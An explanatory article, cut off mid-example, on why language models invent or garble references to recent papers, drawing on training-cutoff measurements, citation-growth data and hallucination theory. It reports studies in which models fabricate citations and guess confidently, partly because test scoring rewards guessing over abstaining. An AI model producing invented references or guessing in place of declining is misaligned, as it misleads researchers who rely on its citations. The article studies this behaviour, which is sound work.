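# Why language models fabricate references to recent literature

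## What a language model can know about a recent paper

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and many researchers now use them to draft papers, including reference lists. Some of the references they produce are to works that don't exist, and this happens more often with recent literature than with older literature. Much of the proposed explanation starts from how much text about a paper existed when the model's developer stopped collecting documents to train it.

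A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, while a distorted reference cites a real work but gets details wrong, such as the title, a co-author, the year or the journal. The line between the two depends on the researchers' criteria. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, accepted a work as real if they could find a match or near-match for both title and authors, so they counted a real article listed under the wrong journal as an error, not a fabrication. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy, and then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and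 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error.

Their prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources and set no dates. Later studies began to vary the date of the work requested. But in 2026 one of them, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found few or no earlier experiments that compared requests for "recent" and "seminal" references.

Newer models still fabricate references, though less often. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Across all the models, small and flagship, the title in 55.4% of responses matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and the rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%.

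### How a model comes to produce a reference

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a document, and its internal numbers, called parameters, are then adjusted to make the piece that actually came next more probable. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion words and parts of words, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If thousands of documents give the same names, title and year in the same order, training on each one makes that sequence slightly more probable, until the first author and the topic are enough to make the rest the most probable continuation. The model can then reproduce the reference, although training never builds a catalogue of papers.

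A model's parametric memory is whatever it can reproduce from training alone. A closed-book test measures this memory by withholding search tools and supplied documents. In one such test, Anthropic (2026) asks its Claude models factual questions on 41 subjects and marks each answer right, wrong or declined. Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, is called abstention.

The same training also teaches a model the form of a reference far better than the content. Every reference list in the training text repeats the template of surnames and initials, a title in the idiom of its field, a journal, a year, and often a DOI (the identifier that publishers register for an article), while any one obscure paper may appear only a handful of times. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe fabricated references as recombinations of author names, title words and venues that are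 common in a field. In their repeated runs, real references recurred more consistently than invented ones, and the titles that recurred most were famous, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. This is what one would expect if a memorised reference has one highly probable continuation and an invented one has many less probable ones. Parts of an invented reference can also be real. Of the nonexistent articles that Walters and Wilder found, 98% carried the name of a real journal.

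Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of why fitting a model to text produces plausible falsehoods. Suppose one uses the model to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's own error rate, when it generates statements, then satisfies roughly

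generated error rate ≳ 2 × sorting error rate

provided that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. Spelling is easy to sort, because it follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A reference has both sorts of content. Its layout resembles spelling, while the fact that these four people wrote that title in that year resembles a birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation and got three different ones, all credible and all wrong, each with a wrong year.

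### When the collecting stops

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no documents were collected for its training. Often it is not quite a single date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but according to the company's training summary, web crawling continued to about May and some data arrived as late as 6 August. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists two dates, July 2025 for the training data and February 2025 for "reliable knowledge". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the latter as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic therefore considers Haiku 4.5's knowledge less extensive and reliable for the last five months of its training data, though for Fable 5.1 the two dates coincide. The effective cutoff, the date to which a model's knowledge of a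 given source best corresponds, can also be earlier than the stated one, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated for several models.

There is a fairly ordinary reason why the last months before a cutoff should be weak: the world has not finished writing about them.

### The trail of one imaginary paper

Suppose four computer scientists write a paper on scheduling jobs in data centres. In November 2020 they post a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed, and in May 2021 a journal publishes the paper. A gap of half a year is normal, at least in medicine. Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, found a median gap of 178 days for COVID-19 preprints that reached a journal, and *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* gives 7.0 months for preprints on other subjects that reached one within a year.

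Suppose four authors post a preprint in 2020, then change the title and add a fifth author during review, and a journal publishes the paper in 2021. The work now has two records, and a reference to either is correct, but one that combines details from both is distorted. The two records are not always linked. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr, 2025) cites earlier checks of the biology server bioRxiv in which between 7.6% and 37.5% of the preprints examined lacked a link to their journal version.

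Suppose a language model's training ends in June 2021, one month after a paper is published. By then the preprint and the journal's page for the article are online, perhaps along with entries in a few databases. The journal's full text may be behind a paywall. In biomedicine, the wait for a free copy has been long. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) reports that manuscripts funded by the US National Institutes of Health and published in 2025 became free to read a median of 374 days after publication, compared with 70 days for those published in 2026. Few papers by other researchers will have cited the new paper by June 2021. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 conference papers from 2017 and found that 1,191 of them (57%) had no citations in Google Scholar six months after publication. Most citations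 in those first months come from a paper's own authors.

If training ends in May 2022 instead, one year after publication, there are more citations to learn from, but still few. In Frachtenberg's sample, 24% of papers were still uncited at twelve months. From then on, the median citation count grew nearly linearly, at 0.43 times the number of months since publication, minus 2.33. This gives the typical paper about three citations after a year. The imaginary paper's title would then appear in about three reference lists, one or two of which may be in later papers by its own authors.

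By May 2026, five years later, only 1.5% of such papers would have no citations, and the median would be 23 citations. The mean is much higher, at 55, because a few papers have thousands.

Papers in other fields are cited more slowly, and some are never cited. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) found that 14.6% of Italian biology papers published in 2001 had a citation by the end of that year, 66.7% by the end of 2003 and 77.8% by the end of 2008. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) reports that 12% of papers in medicine, 27% in the natural sciences and engineering, and 32% in the social sciences were still uncited after five years.

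Citation counts only approximate what matters here, the number of training documents that contain the reference. A citing paper may exist in several copies, though developers remove duplicates, or it may be behind a paywall that crawlers cannot get past. Blog posts, course pages and code repositories add mentions that no citation index counts.

### Absent, thinly covered, well covered

If training ended before November 2020, a closed-book model has no trace of the imaginary paper, and a larger or better-trained model would have none either. Short of a lucky guess, the model can only get the correct reference from a search tool or a document that the user supplies.

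If training ended in June 2021, the paper came out before the cutoff, but its reference appears only a few times in the training text, which is usually too few for the model to learn it. In a controlled test, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted made-up facts in the training text of small models (360 million parameters) and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances, fast over the first 300 or so, and levelled off near 1,000. Frequency also matters in ordinary text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models learn little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities when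 developers continue training them on new documents. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) hypothesizes that if the interval between two encounters with a fact exceeds some threshold, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts.

Kalai and colleagues derive a related bound theoretically. If 20% of the facts of some arbitrary kind appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. They use an old statistical method that estimates how much a sample missed from the share of items that appear in it only once. References that appear only once are probably especially common for papers published in the last months before a model's training cutoff.

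By May 2026, the imaginary paper's reference would probably recur often enough for a model to reproduce it reliably if the paper had hundreds of citations. This is doubtful for the median paper, which has 23. Even if every citing paper appeared in the training text several times, the reference would appear far fewer than 1,000 times. That figure comes from very small models, and larger ones probably need fewer repetitions. Among the models that Topaz and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 4 Scout named a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of responses and the larger Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%, although the comparison does not separate size from other differences in training. A paper's age is only a rough guide to how often its reference recurs, since a widely cited paper from last year can appear more often than a rarely cited one from 2005.

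Thin coverage should also distort references, since some parts of a reference recur more than others. In the responses that Topaz and colleagues could match to a real paper through its identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the rest. Topaz and colleagues did not test why. A plausible reason is that other documents often shorten the list to the first author and "et al.", so the co-authors appear far less often than the title.

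### What the model lacks, and why it answers anyway

A gap in parametric memory explains why a model cannot give the right reference, but not why it gives one at all when it could abstain. When Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained in 52.1% of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, while 24 of the models declined less than 3% of the time. Knowledge and abstention can also change independently from one model to the next. On Anthropic's closed-book questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor and also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined fewer questions.

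Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) conjectures, but did not test, that recent models learn in training to look up and cite sources with search tools and keep producing citations when the tools are off.

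An experiment can study the gap in knowledge by comparing well-covered and thinly covered papers under the same request. An experiment on the model's readiness to answer must keep the model fixed and change what the request demands, for example by requiring a set number of papers from the last few years.

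## Where a model's knowledge ends: a test on dated Wikipedia and news text

A model's training text comes from many sources, and its knowledge of each may end at a different date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. In their example, someone asks a chatbot for tax advice. The developer has announced a 2023 cutoff, but the model's effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022, so the advice is out of date.

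### Dating a model by how well it predicts old pages

The method relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability of 1/10 every time, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. For a text of N pieces, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first piece, and so on,

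perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the opening of a football club's Wikipedia page names the manager, and the club then hires a new one. A model whose training text mostly contains the old version of the page will give the new name a low probability, so its perplexity will be higher on the new version than on the old one.

Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and downloaded a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. For news, which accumulates instead of changing, they took 500 New York Times articles published in each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every page version and article, dropped the most extreme values in each month and averaged the rest.

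Perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity = (this month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. Rescaling hides the size of the differences, since a shallow dip and a deep one both reach 0. Cheng and colleagues note that the low point is not always sharp, and that the effective cutoff should then be treated as a spread of dates.

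### A 2023 copy of Wikipedia and a 2019 model

On the news articles, the results matched the cutoffs the developers had reported. Perplexity rose in early 2020 for models whose web text ended that year.

Results on Wikipedia were more varied. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month. The RedPajamas models' training data included a copy from March 2023, yet these models best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. FalconRW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff of about January 2020 because other websites republish Wikipedia pages.

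Larger models did not have later effective cutoffs. Pythia models with 460 million and 12 billion parameters had their lowest perplexity at the same date, as one would expect if the date depends on the training text they share.

To find out why RedPajamas lagged so far behind, Cheng and colleagues searched its training text for passages resembling their Wikipedia pages and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the matches came from versions older than 2023. They identify two causes.

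One reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Most developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly publishes large copies of the web. A copy made in 2023 includes pages that nobody has updated for years, as well as versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Adding recent copies still helps. Among three models trained on many copies, OLMo used the most recent selection and had the latest effective cutoff.

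The other cause is that developers' filters for removing duplicate text miss many copies, especially those with trivial differences. FalconRW's training text contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in the numbering of their references. In RedPajamas, one version of the page on the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten times. The official March 2023 copy of Wikipedia typically contained each page once, so older versions of a page outnumbered the March 2023 version.

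Most of this evidence is correlational, but one comparison is close to an experiment. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia has two versions, one trained on the Pile as it is and one trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, including those extra copies. The second version lacks the first's sharp low point at March 2020, and its effective cutoff is earlier. The number of copies of a text therefore seems to affect the effective cutoff a good deal, and developers can move the cutoff later by repeating recent text.

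### How knowledge thins before the cutoff

Researchers still use the Wikipedia test, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied it to five further models. But it requires access to a model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial chatbots. For most later measurements, researchers have therefore asked models questions about dated events and looked for the month in which the answers get worse.

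*LLMLagBench* asked each model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its knowledge was weaker for events from the almost two years before Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. Some of the decline reflects reluctance to answer, since the model refused 28.7% of questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second, and 95.1% in the third.

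Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that *LLMLagBench* attributes to OpenAI. After the drop, the model refused only 32.2% of questions and its score averaged 0.19, so it answered most of them and was usually wrong. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much, since GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, avoided refusals by making models choose one of four answers. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 questions about financial facts, such as the day in August 2024 when the S&P 500 closed lowest. They then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy by month, with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of these facts declined over about eight months, starting in October 2025 and reaching the low level in June 2026,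 the month Anthropic states as the model's cutoff.

Harder questions in later months could produce the same curve. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the questions to four older models, released before the periods tested, which scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Between the first and last four months of GPT-6 Astra's test period, the older models' scores fell by about 4 percentage points and Astra's by 50, so changes in difficulty explain very little of Astra's decline.

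The date also depends on the kind of fact. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements but in June on news about industries. A model's knowledge can extend past its stated cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its low level in June 2026, four months after the cutoff that OpenAI gives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may run a few months beyond its stated cutoff and recommends leaving a buffer. A buffer also makes sense when comparing references to papers from before and after a cutoff.

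A model's apparent knowledge also depends on whether it is allowed to abstain. On questions about January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an answer. When Li and colleagues allowed it to abstain, it did so on 96.4% of the questions and was right on 98.4% of the rest. Astra can evidently choose the correct option on many questions where it would abstain if allowed. A request for a reference offers no options, so multiple-choice scores probably overstate what a model could write unaided.

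Two other studies found declines that were not limited to the last few months before a cutoff. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions from daily news and found that models' accuracy fell gradually between 2020 and 2024, both before and after their cutoffs. Accuracy still declined when the models were given recent news articles, so missing training text probably doesn't fully explain it.

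In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on three widely used Python libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. The models were about equally accurate across all releases of a library on functions that had never changed, but their accuracy fell towards the newest releases on functions that had been added, removed or altered. They report that closeness to the models' cutoffs does not explain this decline. A plausible reason is that programmers had written less code using the newer releases, much as researchers have had less time to cite a newer paper.

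### Why a developer may state two dates

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page lists August 2025 as the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and January 2026 as its "training data cutoff". Giving both dates is useful because a model's knowledge can thin out months before its training data ends.

According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, however, the gap between the two dates is six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, three for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The delay before people write about recent events is presumably about the same for each model, so it alone does not explain these differences. Anthropic may have given recent text more weight in some models, as the Pile's creators did with Wikipedia, or judged reliability differently, but this is a guess.

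The measurements by Li and colleagues give some support to February 2025, the earlier of Anthropic's two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's accuracy on their financial questions dropped from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February. But the estimate is imprecise. When they repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most of the estimated dates fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

A single cutoff date can be a poor guide to what a model knows. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both Haiku 5.5's reliable knowledge and its training data, but the model's accuracy on financial facts had already fallen to its low level by that month.

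Many experiments on references sort papers by whether they were published before or after a model's cutoff, so using the wrong date can lead to errors. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* page says that Sonnet 4.6 "was trained on data up until August 2025", but the developer documentation gives that month as the model's reliable knowledge date. A researcher who relied on the page would treat a paper from October 2025 as absent from the training data, although the data runs to January 2026.

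### Knowing about a change and giving the old answer

A model that has learned a recent fact may still not use it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test 67 models. It gave each model the old address of a ward (the smallest administrative unit) and asked which province the ward was in.

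To find out which models knew of the reform, Phan and Nguyen began the question with a phrase meaning "after the 2025 reorganisation". A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of the wards whose old province had been merged into one with a different name. At least 20 models passed. When Phan and Nguyen asked the same 20 models the question without that phrase, 14 of them gave only the new province at most 11% of the time.

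Adding a date to the question often changed the answer. When the question began with "as of" and a post-reform month, without mentioning any change, six of the 20 models gave the new province every time. The position of the date mattered too. Phan and Nguyen also put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

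The old addresses in the questions may have prompted some of the old answers. To test this, Phan and Nguyen left out the abolished districts and used ward names that existed both before and after the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of these wards and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. The old addresses therefore seem to explain the outdated answers from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but not those from the other two models. The strict scoring also makes some models look more outdated than they are. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers to the plain question, but it mentioned the new province in 86%, usually after the old one.

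Knowledge of the reform was also shallow. Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two other models identified the new province for 68% to 84% of the wards tested, but the new name for at most 4% of the renamed wards. News reports presumably repeated the list of merged provinces far more often than the names of thousands of wards.

Phan and Nguyen did not examine any training data, but they suggest that the old map may dominate because older text about it is plentiful and because, as Cheng and colleagues found, effective cutoffs often lag behind stated ones. If models treat papers the same way, an undated request will tend to bring up older work even when the model could reproduce something newer. Naming a recent period might then retrieve real papers that the model would otherwise have omitted, but it might also direct the model to a period from which it can retrieve little.

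### From news and provinces to scholarly papers

None of these tests had a model produce a scholarly reference, so applying their results to papers is an inference, and some results carry over better than others. The RedPajamas result depends on pages that people keep rewriting. A published paper rarely changes, so apart from preprints that later appear in a journal, few papers have old versions that could outnumber the new one. New York Times articles are a closer comparison, and for them the effective cutoff was about the same as the one the developers stated.

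But text about a paper accumulates much more slowly than text about a news story. *LLMLagBench* grouped news articles by day and selected stories from them, and on average ten outlets had reported each story. The median computer systems paper in Frachtenberg's sample had about three citations after a year. A model's knowledge of papers therefore probably thins over a longer period than the eight months that Li and colleagues found for Haiku 5.5 on financial facts. It is hard to say how much longer without testing references directly.

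## Citation counts and correct references: a test of GPT-4.1

If models get references wrong because the papers rarely appear in their training text, they should reproduce references to frequently mentioned papers more accurately than references to rarely mentioned ones. Outsiders cannot count how often a paper appears in a commercial model's training text, so Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used the paper's citation count as a proxy and compared it with how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced the reference.

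### A hundred references on twenty topics

Niimi chose twenty active topics in computer science, such as diffusion models, and asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each. The model had no search tool, and its stated cutoff was June 2024. The prompt gave a template with fields for authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and forbade any explanation. GPT-4.1 could leave a field blank if unsure, but had no natural way to say that it knew fewer than five papers. Niimi acknowledges that this format effectively prevented the model from declining to answer.

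Niimi asked for only a few papers per topic because GPT-4.1 had fabricated more entries in trial runs when asked for many at once.

Niimi looked up each reference on Google Scholar, mainly by title, and gave it 2 points if every detail was right, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if no such paper existed. According to Niimi's extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), 15 references were completely correct, 68 were distorted and 17 were fabricated. The existence rate (the share of references that match a real publication) was therefore 83%, but about four in five of the matching references contained at least one error.

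Niimi then split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 points and the less-cited group 0.725. This gap probably overstates the effect of citation count, because a fabricated paper has no citations and scores 0 by definition. Niimi does not say which group the fabricated papers went into. If all 17 were in the less-cited group, the averages imply that GPT-4.1 got 12 of 49 references completely right in the more-cited group and 3 of the 34 real references in the less-cited group. That is still a sizeable difference, but the numbers are small.

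### How accuracy rises with citations

A three-point scale is coarse, so Niimi also measured how close each generated reference was to the true one. Niimi used a small language model to turn both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, which is close to 1 for nearly identical texts. A correct reference to the Swin Transformer paper scored 0.995. A reference to "Mega", a real paper, scored 0.798, although GPT-4.1 had invented the co-authors, journal, volume and pages.

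Among the 81 real papers in this analysis, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted line was

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so a tenfold increase in citations goes with an increase of about 0.20 in similarity, whether from 10 to 100 citations or from 1,000 to 10,000. The experiment with planted facts described earlier found the same logarithmic shape when it varied the number of appearances directly, which makes it more plausible that citation counts are tracking something about the training text.

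Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1 begins to shift from inventing details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and that its recall is near-verbatim above 1,248. I would not rely on either threshold.

Ninety citations is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, where similarity is halfway between the lowest and highest values in the sample. Every such curve has a midpoint, so this one isn't evidence of a sudden change. The other number, 1,248, is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references. GPT-4.1 made errors in the references for many papers with more citations than that. For example, it gave the wrong last author, year, journal, volume and pages for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has 12,218 citations. At 1,248 citations, the straight line predicts a similarity of 0.76, lower than the distorted "Mega" reference's.

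Recall does seem to become more dependable as citation counts rise. The scatter around the line was about a third as large among the most-cited third of papers as among the least-cited third.

Among the 68 distorted references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that co-authors and journals are rarely mentioned outside reference lists, which was also suggested earlier as a reason for invented co-authors.

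The year showed no relation to citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 estimates a plausible year from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for recent papers and its template used 2023 as the sample year. Niimi prints four erroneous references to well-cited papers, and all four give 2023, though the papers date from 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Four selected examples can't settle whether the prompt had this effect, but they are what we would expect if a request for recent work can shift the date of a paper that the model has otherwise learned quite well.

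GPT-4.1 can also get the reference to a heavily cited paper wrong when that paper resembles another. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 listed the right authors but gave the title of neither paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi scored this as a distorted reference to the 2020 paper, which has 19,612 citations, but a stricter checker could call it fabricated.

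### Why a citation count is an imperfect stand-in

Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025, sixteen months after GPT-4.1's cutoff, so they include citations that cannot have affected its training. This mismatch is worst for the newest papers. A paper from early 2024 might have had a handful of citations at the cutoff and a thousand by October 2025.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a paper with no citations often appears online in its authors' CVs, on their institutions' pages and in several publication indexes. Niimi chose Google Scholar partly because it covers preprints, reports and other web sources, so its counts should reflect a paper's overall presence online better than those of narrower databases.

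A more serious limitation is that GPT-4.1 chose the papers. Half of its references had more than 818 citations, while the median computer systems paper in Frachtenberg's sample had 23 after five years. This skew toward highly cited work is common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

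The few rarely cited papers in Niimi's sample are therefore ones that GPT-4.1 could recall. Those it could not recall never entered the sample, because it named a better-known paper or invented one instead. On a random selection of papers, accuracy would probably fall faster at low citation counts than Niimi's line suggests.

This matters for recent literature because almost all new papers have few citations. At the growth rate Frachtenberg measured, the median paper would need about 18 years to reach 90 citations. A model without web search should therefore handle a typical paper from the year before its training cutoff much like an obscure paper from 2005. This is an inference, since Niimi did not analyse accuracy by publication date. GPT-4.1's poor results on LoRA, a fairly new technique for adapting language models, weakly support it, but with only five references per topic, they could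 easily be due to chance.

### Depression and two less familiar disorders

Comparing topics avoids some of these problems, because the request can stay the same while the amount of literature varies. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, did this with GPT-4o in June 2025. They requested a general literature review and a specialised one on digital treatments for each of three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder has been studied heavily, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) least of the three. Every prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the last ten years.

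GPT-4o produced 176 references. Linardon and colleagues searched for each in Google Scholar and, if necessary, in other databases and the relevant journal issue. They counted 35 as fabricated, distributed as follows:

| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
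| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The accuracy of the real references followed a similar pattern, with 64% free of errors for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder, and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Many fabricated references also looked convincing on a quick check. Of the 33 with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

Thin coverage fits the contrast between depression and the other two disorders well. The request for recent work can't explain that contrast, because every prompt included it. Linardon and colleagues put the number of trials of digital treatments at more than 100 for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. On those figures, thin coverage should have made the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder the worst of the six, but it wasn't. However, each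 cell of the table comes from a single review, and that one had only 17 references, so a second run could give quite different results.

The number of papers available to cite is also a confound, because a small field has fewer papers as well as fewer mentions of each one. Someone who asks for 20 references on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder may be asking for more than exist, and GPT-4o might then fabricate some even if it remembered every real paper perfectly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having too few papers from the effect of each paper being mentioned less. The same problem arises with a request for papers from the last few months.

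### A lower bound from facts seen once

The bound from Kalai and colleagues mentioned earlier comes from a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is correct, and the correct one is random and independent of the answers to other questions. The training text consists of N examples, each of which pairs a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". The once-seen share is

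once-seen share = (number of questions answered exactly once) / N

For any method of training, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays E is 364, so 2/E is about half a percentage point. For references E is so large that 2/E is close to zero. The next term accounts for chance variation in which facts the training text includes. It is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million.

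The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of the real text made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If such answers make up 70% of the output but 60% of the real text, δ is 0.10. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small in a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, because a large δ would mean that a simple adjustment could still improve the model's predictions.

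Alan Turing devised the statistical method behind the once-seen share. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and each of 20 is the only one of its species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is roughly 20%. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in a training text, many others are probably missing from it.

So the facts a model has seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents the same theorem, and its supplement describes an ideal model that comes close to the bound. That model recalls every fact it has seen, even once, and errs only on facts it has never seen.

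The theorem doesn't count "I don't know" as an appearance of the fact in the training text, or as an error when the model says it. A model that always abstained would therefore have an error rate of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model would be badly calibrated. If only 5% of the training examples were abstentions, δ would be 0.95. Developers can reduce errors after the initial training by teaching a model to abstain more, though tests that reward guessing discourage this.

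The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. Relaxing the assumption that facts are arbitrary can instead help a model. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study fields such as materials science, where some unseen statements are more plausible than others and a model can guess a few true ones. That is unlikely to help much with references, because a paper's topic reveals little about who wrote it.

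Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements, each giving a film's title, director, genre, year and two of its actors, and varied how many statements appeared only once. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This increase is smaller than the once-seen share alone would give, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the once-seen share.

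### A worked example: papers from the last quarter

Suppose that 1,000 papers from the last quarter before a model's cutoff appear in its training text, 400 of them exactly once. These numbers are invented, and applying the theorem to these papers is an inference.

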